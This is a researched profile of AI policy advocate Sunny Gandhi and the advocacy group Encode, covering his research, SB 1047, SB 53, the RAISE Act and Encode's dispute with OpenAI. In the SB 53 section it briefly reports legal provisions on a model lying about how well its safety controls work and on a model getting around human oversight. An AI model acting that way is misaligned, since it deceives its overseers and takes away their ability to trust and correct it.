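# Sunny Gandhi of Encode: career and work on AI policy

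## Who is Sunny Gandhi, and how did he come to AI policy?

Sunny Gandhi is an American AI policy advocate and co-executive director of Encode, a US advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded in July 2020 as Encode Justice. He studied computer science, joined the group as a student and now works in Washington, D.C. In August 2026, when he was 24, TIME put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. In TIME's *Sunny Gandhi* (2026), Harry Booth described him as the leader of Encode's efforts to get states to regulate AI. Encode's current staff biography, *Sunny Gandhi*, lists his work on bills in California, New York and Illinois, and on federal measures that include limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

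Much of this work concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used computing power as a test (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Encode co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it and works with its author, the legislator who carries it, whereas in Congress the sponsor is a legislator. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence* names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as another sponsor of SB 1047. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a progressive nonprofit wanted a state-owned computing cluster for academics, and someone apparently made a deal to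 add its wish list to the bill.

Federal preemption is when federal law overrides state law. In AI policy, the term mostly refers to federal proposals to block or cancel state AI laws. Gandhi opposes these proposals, and told TIME that Congress must regulate AI itself before it stops the states from doing so.

### Studies and first jobs

Gandhi comes from the Chicago area and graduated from Indiana University in May 2024 with a bachelor's degree in computer science. His early jobs are less clear. *Sunny Gandhi*, an Encode Justice biography from his last year as a student, lists internships in "technical AI roles" at NASA and the consultancy Deloitte, work with the US State Department, and a then-current internship at the law firm Mayer Brown. It also lists him as an affiliated researcher at the Observatory on Social Media, a research centre at Indiana.

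The Federalist Society's *Sunny Gandhi*, a later speaker's page at the conservative legal organisation, calls the internships "technical roles". It lists a nuclear energy company alongside NASA and Deloitte, and omits the State Department and Mayer Brown. The society notes that speakers supply most of these texts themselves. None of the biographies names the nuclear company, dates the jobs or explains what he did in them. He was an undergraduate until May 2024 and already held a senior post at Encode Justice by then, so the jobs were probably student placements or something similar, rather than an earlier career in engineering.

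### Research at Indiana

The student biography also mentions papers on cloud-based AI services, the 2022 midterm elections, and using large language models for legal reasoning. All three papers exist. A team wrote each one, and Gandhi was not a lead author on any of them.

The cloud paper came first, in July 2021, nearly three years before he graduated. In *Using GAS for Speedy Generation of Hybrid Multi-Cloud Auto Generated AI Services*, von Laszewski, Orlowski and colleagues (2021) presented a tool for scientists who can write a useful analysis but don't know how to put it online. The tool turns ordinary Python functions into a web service, which other programs can call over the internet. Gandhi was fifth of the paper's eight authors, seven of them at Indiana and one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Von Laszewski's group later explained in *Hybrid Reusable Computational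 Analytics Workflow Management with Cloudmesh* (2022) that the aim was to let non-experts host such services, and to support several cloud companies so that nobody became tied to one. The tool became part of a larger package, Cloudmesh, whose developers still called its service generator a prototype in *Towards Experiment Execution in Support of Community Benchmark Workflows for HPC* (2025).

*A Multi-Platform Collection of Social Media Posts* (Aiyappa, DeVerna and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of posts about the 2022 US midterm elections. Most research on political talk online had looked at one platform, usually Twitter, because its data was easy to get. The team gathered posts from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and 4chan between 1 October and 25 December 2022. They first collected posts containing a few obvious phrases, such as "midterm election". For each platform except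 4chan, they then listed the 50 words and 50 word pairs that most often appeared alongside those phrases. Three authors checked these terms by hand and added the relevant ones to the search list, and the team repeated the procedure for three rounds in all. They kept "mail-in vote" but rejected "abortion" because so much of the talk about it was unrelated to the elections. The team also compiled 4,508 social media accounts belonging to as many as 1,011 candidates for the House and Senate.

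Before filtering, more than half of the posts collected on some days were about something else, such as fan voting for the American Music Awards or a state election in Gujarat. After filtering, Aiyappa and colleagues read 860 sampled posts from Twitter, 860 from Reddit and 860 from Meta's two platforms combined, and judged about nine in ten to be relevant. Gandhi was twelfth of 16 authors and was affiliated with the university's Luddy School of Informatics, not the Observatory. His later biographies describe the paper as research on "cross-platform information analysis at AAAI", which is a little generous. The paper mainly supplies data for other people to analyse, and it appeared at the web and social media conference of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, not at its main conference. Researchers still cite it, for example in *Social Media Data Toolkit* (2026).

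LegalBench is the best known of the three, and his biographies make their largest claim about it. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues assembled its 162 tasks from 36 sources (*LEGALBENCH*, 2023). They adapted some tasks from existing datasets, got some from legal scholars who had coded cases for their own research and never released the results, and wrote others specifically for the benchmark. A public call for tasks went out in August 2022.

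LegalBench follows the way American lawyers learn to analyse a case: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and reach a conclusion. It treats these four steps as separate skills and adds two more, interpreting legal texts and understanding how a legal argument works. One task concerns the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of law on the sale of goods. The model receives the rule that the code covers movable things while the common law covers services and real estate. It then reads that Alice has agreed to sell Bob her bike, and has to answer which law governs the contract. The conclusion test scores only the answer. The application test also requires an explanation, which is marked once for errors and once for reasoning. An explanation that restates the rule and gives the right result earns the first mark, but to earn the second it must also point out that a bike is a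 good.

The tasks are spread unevenly across the six skills. Nearly three quarters test interpretation, largely of contracts and similar documents, and only five tasks test the recall of rules. Most are yes-or-no questions. Guha and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks used short texts, leaned heavily on American law and left out questions on which reasonable lawyers differ, which make up a large part of legal work. They tested 20 models, all from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now out of date.

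The LegalBench paper doesn't make clear what Gandhi contributed. It has 40 authors. Four led the project and the other 36 are listed alphabetically by first name, so his place, thirty-seventh, doesn't indicate how much he did. The authors are the people who contributed tasks, but the paper's overview of the tasks credits none to him by name. His biography on the Federalist Society's site, which Tech Policy Press' *Sunny Gandhi* repeats almost word for word, describes him as "pioneering a benchmark for testing AI legal reasoning capabilities". "Pioneering" is a fair description of LegalBench, which Guha and colleagues believed to be the first open-source project of its kind in law, but it overstates what one of 40 contributors did. His student biography said only that he had published on the subject, and Encode's current one doesn't mention his research.

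### Joining Encode Justice

Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice by his senior year at Indiana. An early version of Encode Justice's *Sunny Gandhi* places him in Bloomington, the university's home town, and mentions the work on legal reasoning, which came out in August 2023, so he held the post by the 2023–24 academic year. He may well have joined earlier in a smaller role, but his biographies and his own article on the subject give neither the date he joined nor the name of the person who brought him in.

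Gandhi explained why he joined Encode Justice in an opinion article for Fortune (2024), published on 20 May, the month he graduated. He recalled that when he was growing up, AI meant science fiction, like Iron Man's assistant, and jokes about Siri. By the time he finished university, his classmates were using ChatGPT for calculus and political essays, teenage girls were being targeted with deepfake pornography, and entry-level jobs in fields such as investment banking were starting to come under pressure. He feared that these were a small preview of what was coming, and wrote that "this fear led me to join—and help lead—Encode Justice".

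Gandhi spent most of the article arguing that companies will not restrain themselves. He pointed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked Congress for regulation while his company worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He argued that competition for billions of dollars would push firms to cut corners, much as it had with social media. He also worried that AI could lead to catastrophe. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat champions at the board game Go, had found moves that its makers did not understand, and he asked readers to imagine a similar system designing biological molecules for someone who wanted a weapon.

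He addressed the objection that regulation ends in capture, with large companies shaping the rules to suit themselves. He answered that there is no other legitimate way to make AI systems secure, and that the technology moves too fast for traditional regulation. His answer supports acting quickly, but it doesn't show how to keep the companies from writing the rules. Speed might even help them, since they have the lawyers and engineers to produce the first drafts.

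Gandhi also used the article to promote AI 2030, a list of demands that Encode Justice had launched four days earlier. The demands ranged from audits for discrimination to a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The reasons he gave may be sincere, but he also hoped to persuade his readers of them. He mentioned that at college he had helped code an AI tool for analysing legal briefs. He was either describing LegalBench loosely, since it is a test of models, or referring to another project.

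At first, Gandhi rejected advice to settle for smaller policy changes, writing in Fortune that "incrementalism is untenable in the face of exponential timelines." Four months later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Gandhi told TIME that the veto was "a real punch in the face", and Booth reported that Encode came back with a more incremental strategy and helped to pass narrower laws.

### The "moral chasm"

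The veto also prompted his best-known line, which Encode featured in shortened form on its home page in 2025: "It's a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street." Gandhi made the remark to the writer of an opinion article that The Guardian published and Encode reprinted on its site. He said that when ordinary people hear that technology giants are building the most powerful tools in history yet resist simple measures against catastrophe, they react with disbelief and outrage, and that this made the dispute more than a disagreement over policy.

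The line is a claim about public opinion, and the article cites polls as evidence. Six statewide polls had found strong majorities for SB 1047, and in a national poll 80% of Americans wanted Newsom to sign it. The writer conceded that groups friendly to the bill had run or paid for these polls, but added that 62% of Californians still supported it in a September poll that an opponent of the bill had collaborated on. The polls are good evidence that the bill was popular, but they don't establish outrage, which is a stronger reaction than support. The divide also wasn't neatly between the industry and everyone else, because more than 110 current and former employees of the five leading AI companies had endorsed the bill.

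Gandhi was still making the same argument in 2026, when Booth asked how he competes with industry lobbyists. He replied that he had the easier job, with "an incredible amount of public opinion on our side".

### From vice president to co-executive director

Gandhi remained vice president of political affairs after he graduated and after the group changed its name to Encode. It is less clear when he gave up the title. A copy of Encode's *Sunny Gandhi* page from October 2025 still has it, but that page is unreliable because it also describes him as a senior undergraduate, 17 months after he graduated. In a copy of the team page from 25 March 2026, Encode listed Gandhi and his colleague Adam Billen under the heading "Co-Executive Director" but still described both as vice presidents in the text below, which it had evidently not yet updated. By July 2026 the headings and text matched.

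There appears to be no dated announcement of the promotion. He had the new title by 25 March 2026, and the half-finished page suggests the change was recent.

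## How did Encode Justice become Encode, and who runs it with him?

Encode started as a campaign against a single California ballot measure, Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Sneha Revanur launched Encode Justice in July 2020 with about ten friends and classmates, when she was 15 and at high school in San Jose. An article about racial bias in criminal justice software had drawn her to the subject, according to *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, a profile in her college newspaper, The Williams Record. Volunteers, including a student in Virginia who had seen Revanur's posts on Instagram, phoned voters. The measure lost by 13 percentage points that November. The Christian Science Monitor's *An uprising* notes that Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties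 Union (ACLU) also opposed it, so it is hard to say how much the students' calls mattered.

The group stayed together after the vote and took on other uses of AI, especially facial recognition. By June 2021 it had more than a dozen chapters and was working on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State. Members had also lobbied Congress for a national ban on facial recognition. Its education director, Vidya Bharadwaj, emailed high school teachers and offered to speak to their classes over Zoom. She showed one class in Mississippi how a computer model could undervalue homes owned by Black families, and estimated that the group's talks had reached more than 3,000 students in four months. Metz reported for CNN, in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, that high schoolers ran almost all of this.

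The chapters chose their own campaigns. The digital rights group EFF (2024) interviewed the leader of the North Carolina chapter. Its members, who were high school and college students, had lobbied the Cary town council to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance, pressed the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data, and collected students' accounts of surveillance at school.

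The figures for the group's size appear to come from the group itself. The group had 600 students in 2023, according to The Williams Record, and more than 1,000 by June 2024, according to EFF. According to an old version of Encode's website, it had more than 50 chapters and its workshops had reached 20,000 students. None of these figures measures how many members were active at any one time.

### From volunteers to a professional staff

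Revanur's own view of AI changed. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said that in 2020 she had worried that courts and other institutions would overestimate biased or unreliable AI systems and hand decisions over to them. Friends tried and failed to persuade her that much more capable systems were coming. ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, and using it every day convinced her that she had been wrong. She now thinks society is underestimating AI.

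She gave two reasons for moving away from the volunteer network. It was good at getting people to call their member of Congress, but its unpaid high school and college students rarely achieved political results, and she decided it wasn't worth the effort. She had also become uneasy about speaking for other people. She said views on AI vary widely and are often half-formed, and she didn't want to exaggerate support that might not exist. Encode now brings together groups that already have firm positions, such as child safety organisations, and lets them speak for themselves.

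Revanur's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that a grassroots movement might be better placed now that so many people are angry about AI. Revanur's answer about results is a judgement from experience, and she gave no figures. Her point about representation is more persuasive, but it clearly departs from how the group used to present itself. As late as December 2024, Encode told a federal court that it was "uniquely qualified" to speak for the public interest because it represented a movement of young people.

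Encode's newer strategy is to build political power as well as pass bills. Revanur described it as "if you do everything, you will win", though in practice Encode is more selective. One method she described is to make a safety measure that a few AI companies already take voluntarily a legal requirement for all of them. She would hold back tougher measures until there is enough support, and said that SB 1047 may have made things worse by requiring too much too soon.

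Coalition partners with different aims may agree only on weak demands. To avoid this, Revanur said, Encode sets firm limits on what it will support. When a partner asks it to back a child safety bill, for example, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks how the bill would affect free speech. Revanur also relies on trust from earlier campaigns, which she said makes allies more willing to talk through a disputed line of text.

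The staff is still small. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025. An early 2026 copy of Encode's staff page listed seven people, including Revanur, and a later one listed ten. Most of the new hires had already worked in policy. Seve Christian, who directs California policy, spent seven years in the state legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, had advised the deputy secretary of commerce.

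### The change of name

Encode Justice probably shortened its name to Encode in the last months of 2024. It was still Encode Justice in June 2024, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast* used that name when introducing Gandhi in an episode looking back on the SB 1047 campaign. The earliest dated use of "Encode" alone appears to be in a court filing of 27 December 2024. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an undated press release about a law signed on 23 December, also uses the short name. The old web address stayed in use a little longer, since Encode's *What We Do* page there uses the new name and mentions work from early 2025.

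Encode Justice appears to have become Encode without an announcement or published explanation. Revanur had put a lot of thought into the original name. In Encode's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, which first ran in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she said the name expressed the aim of building justice into technology from the start, rather than stopping technology.

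The group changed how it described itself over the same period. On its old site, it called itself the world's first and largest youth movement for "safe, equitable AI". By the end of 2024, its press releases described it as America's leading youth voice for bipartisan AI policy and US technological leadership, and its 2026 home page describes it as "a small advocacy team".

### Who does what

Revanur is Encode's founder and president. She transferred from Williams College to Stanford, where she studied symbolic systems, which combines computing with the study of the mind. In July 2023 she joined a White House roundtable on AI with Vice President Kamala Harris, and that September she was the youngest person on TIME's first list of influential people in AI. She led the organisation while still a student. Gandhi told Goldman in October 2025 that Revanur wasn't yet a full-time employee because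 she was in college. She is based in San Francisco, while Gandhi, Calvin and Adam Billen work in Washington.

Billen is Gandhi's co-executive director. He holds a triple degree in data science, political science and Russian from American University. By early 2025 he was vice president of public policy, according to a release Revanur posted about a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. In the complaint, Encode and two other groups accused the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, of deceptive and unfair practices. Billen's biography also lists work on child safety and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes.

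It isn't clear how Gandhi and Billen divide the job. In its biographies, Encode credits both men with work against federal preemption and on the nuclear weapons law, but it writes that Gandhi "led" these efforts and that Billen "helped". Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Billen runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies, but she didn't mention Gandhi in the interview.

Calvin is general counsel and runs state affairs. He has a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford, and previously worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. During the SB 1047 campaign he worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill with Encode. Encode (2024) used his current titles in a press release of 29 December, so he had changed jobs within about three months of the veto. McGrail also came from the Action Fund.

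### Who pays for it

The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, supplied most of Encode Justice's early money, according to *Encode Justice*, a critical profile on the conservative website InfluenceWatch. The profile describes the Omidyar Network as left-leaning and accuses Encode Justice of seeking "censorship" of AI. It also lists the America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations as funders. In its early years the group was a project of Future Incubator, which handles money and administration for youth organisations.

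On its 2026 home page, Encode still names the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance, but not Omidyar. The other funders it names are the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or "executives at top AI companies". As worded, the rule doesn't cover those companies' investors or ordinary employees. The page gives no amounts and doesn't name individual donors.

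### The dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary that ran the business and capped its investors' returns. On 26 December 2024, OpenAI set out a plan to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance a public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now had a rival AI company, was already suing to stop the conversion. On 27 December, Encode asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode supported only Musk's request to block the restructuring during the case.

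The brief's main argument was about legal duties. Under Delaware law, a charity's directors must advance its charitable purpose, which for OpenAI was safe AI that benefits humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty to the public. Encode also thought two safeguards would not survive the change. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The nonprofit's board could also cancel all investors' equity if safety required it. Encode then argued that control over such a technology was itself a charitable asset, and that the nonprofit should not sell it at any price. This last argument depends heavily on OpenAI's own forecasts of how far the technology will transform society.

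Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the brief in Encode's press release. The court accepted the brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The court later turned down a brief from former OpenAI employees.

The court accepted Encode's brief, but in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because it was a "toss-up" whether Musk could show that a charitable trust had ever existed. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she still offered an early trial, citing the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. Encode had also stressed the public interest, but nothing in the reported ruling shows that its brief influenced her.

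The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the conversion whether or not Musk had the right to sue. Critics appealed to them through a campaign called Not For Private Gain, which Encode says it co-led. The campaign aimed to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control and to get more money for the nonprofit.

In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas for documents on Encode and Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It covered documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to a news report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin said no such documents existed. The subpoena also covered his private communications about SB 53, then before the California legislature. Encode replied that it would hand over nothing because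 Musk did not fund it, and Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had not responded.

He waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before giving his full account on X on 10 October. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said he had received a similar demand. He wrote that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

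Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that he described subpoenas as a normal way to find out and said it was also normal to have a sheriff serve them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

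Kwon had some grounds for asking about money, since Encode had chosen to enter the lawsuit and its public list of funders is incomplete. Encode had already told the court in its brief that no outsider paid for the filing, but that statement didn't cover the rest of its budget. Kwon's explanation is much weaker on SB 53, because OpenAI didn't need a lawyer's private messages about a state bill to ask about Musk's money, least of all while the bill was under negotiation. This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but the demand did affect Encode's work. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the staff worried about their conversations with legislators leaking and had to take security precautions.

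OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control of it. Encode had failed to stop the conversion, but it claims on its home page to have "improved the outcome", with a link to news that Delaware's attorney general had finished reviewing the deal. The result is closer to what Encode wanted than the December 2024 plan was, but Encode's share of the credit is uncertain because the campaign had other members and two state governments were involved.

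Encode and OpenAI now get on better. After the subpoena became public, Revanur issued a statement criticising OpenAI but calling its concerns about collusion reasonable. Qureshi suggested that this looked like appeasement. Revanur replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where it worked and needed to be able to talk to them. OpenAI has since backed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits. Revanur attributed its support partly to pressure from its employees.

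Gandhi's known part in the dispute is small. He told Goldman that it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". The press release on the brief quotes Calvin and Revanur but not him, and Encode's staff page mentions the restructuring work in Calvin's biography but not Gandhi's.

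## What has he done on state AI safety laws?

The clearest evidence of Gandhi's own work on state law is his 2024 testimony for SB 1047, a California bill. He also spoke for Encode Justice after Governor Newsom vetoed it. Three narrower bills have since become law in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Encode says in its current biography of Gandhi that he worked on all four bills, but doesn't describe what he did.

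### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to make the largest AI developers test their models for catastrophic dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack power grids. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill's main requirements a year later in its analysis of SB 53. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to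 hire outside auditors, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. Employees could have reported violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. Fines for a model that did serious harm, or was about to, could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

Wiener still described the bill as light-touch. At a July 2024 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he pointed out that developers would need no licence to train or release a model. Only the attorney general could sue, and he said this could happen only if a developer had neglected its duties and catastrophe had followed. Joe Patterson, a committee member, replied that nobody on either side had described the bill to him as light-touch. He liked the idea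 of testing but feared that the penalties would put off investors. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, testified that it was too early for a law and noted that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Wiener answered that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s.

CalMatters, a Californian news site, lists Gandhi as having testified on SB 1047 at that hearing and at a Senate committee hearing on 23 April. The list doesn't show how much he said. In July each side could call two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each, while other supporters could give only their name, organisation and position. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered questions for the bill's supporters. Gandhi may have been the other main witness, or he may only have stated Encode Justice's support.

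Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill. Wiener had invited Encode Justice to help get it to the governor's desk, according to The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). The group coordinated much of the support from Hollywood, where 120 celebrities, including Mark Ruffalo and Shonda Rhimes, signed a letter to Newsom. Revanur said the message was that Newsom would have to sign the bill to keep his legacy as a progressive leader.

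It is unclear how much Gandhi contributed to this campaign. His older biography at Tech Policy Press says he "led Encode's co-sponsorship" of SB 1047, while Encode's current one says only that he worked on it. The stronger wording is plausible, since he ran political affairs at the time. But The Stanford Daily credited the Hollywood letter to the group and quoted Revanur, without mentioning Gandhi.

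The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), and both chambers had approved it by early September.

### The veto

Newsom was still openly undecided days before the veto. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that the outcome depended on how persuasive the last caller had been, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*.

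In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored where a company used its model, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

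His first objection is a good reason to widen the bill, but the veto left both large and small models without rules. His second objection works better against other kinds of AI law. Where a company uses a system matters a great deal for preventing biased hiring, but less for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help with a weapon could ask a general-purpose chatbot.

Other critics worried about research. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that students needed access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. She also argued that a "kill switch" would hold back researchers, who already had far less data and computing power than the big companies. Her concern was reasonable because developers might stop releasing open-weight models if they feared being held responsible for downloaded copies. Russell Wald, who ran Stanford's institute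 for human-centred AI, thought the law should regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology itself. He called the feared harms speculative but was open to mandatory incident reporting, which later became a central part of SB 53.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener said Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms, which he had publicly invited in July, while there was still time to amend the bill.

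Gandhi's longest known statement on state law is in the same release. He called the veto disappointing and said AI was "too powerful to be unleashed" in a way that left young people to bear the consequences. He warned that without safeguards, AI might soon disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. He said Encode Justice would keep pushing for rules that protected the public and fostered innovation, arguing that people deserved both and did not have to choose.

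That is more a hope than an argument, and it doesn't answer Li, who had described a specific harm. SB 1047 would have addressed part of her complaint by planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. But more computing power wouldn't have helped students if companies had stopped releasing their models.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The final votes were 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025).

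SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their safety practices, not to adopt particular ones. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts most duties on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

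A developer must report catching a model lying about how well its safety controls work if the lie makes a catastrophe materially more likely. No law anywhere had covered this kind of incident before, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

In SB 53, Wiener kept CalCompute and whistleblower protections from SB 1047 but dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the checks on computing customers and the large fines. Early versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but amendments in September 2025 removed them to meet opponents' concerns. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final changes, according to CalMatters' *Require AI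 to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also argued that the revenue threshold ignored small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This second argument had good support, because the expert group Newsom set up after the veto had given the same warning.

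Encode was again a co-sponsor of the bill, SB 53, this time with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. People other than Gandhi spoke for Encode. Encode (2025) quoted Revanur and Calvin when Wiener expanded the bill in July, and Billen explained the finished law on a podcast, according to TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed*. Gandhi may have done substantial work on SB 53, but the evidence for it is his biography.

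Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode helped negotiate one important provision, on models that companies use internally without releasing them. This matters because a developer's most capable model may not be public yet. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

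The provision made it into the final law in a weaker form. An earlier version would have made the internal risk assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. It also helped Encode that the governor's expert group had called oversight of internal testing critical, because anyone negotiating for the provision could quote Newsom's own advisers.

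### Did SB 1047 have to fail?

Revanur argues that SB 1047, although it failed, made SB 53 possible. She said the first campaign got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI, built a coalition and gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office. It also got Newsom's attention, and he set up the expert group whose recommendations became the core of SB 53.

The last link, from the group to SB 53, is well documented. Newsom announced the group with his veto and chose Li as one of its leaders. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener added its ideas on transparency and incident reporting to SB 53 the next month. The committee's analysis described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The claim that SB 1047 had to fail is much harder to support. If Newsom had signed it, California would have had stronger rules a year earlier. A modest bill in 2024 might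 also have built the same coalition without a defeat.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain why he signed SB 53 either. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The expert group gave him a respectable reason to sign, but the biggest difference between the bills was that SB 53 demanded far less of developers.

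### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original bill was closer to SB 1047. It covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They would have had to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" steps against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would also have barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks. Fines could have reached $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

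The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, objected that no developer could foresee every harmful use of its products. It told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that companies would probably withhold advanced models from New York instead of making them safer.

Governor Kathy Hochul then tried to replace almost the whole bill with language nearly identical to SB 53, sources told Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Technology companies had lobbied for changes, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to pass her amendments the following year. She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

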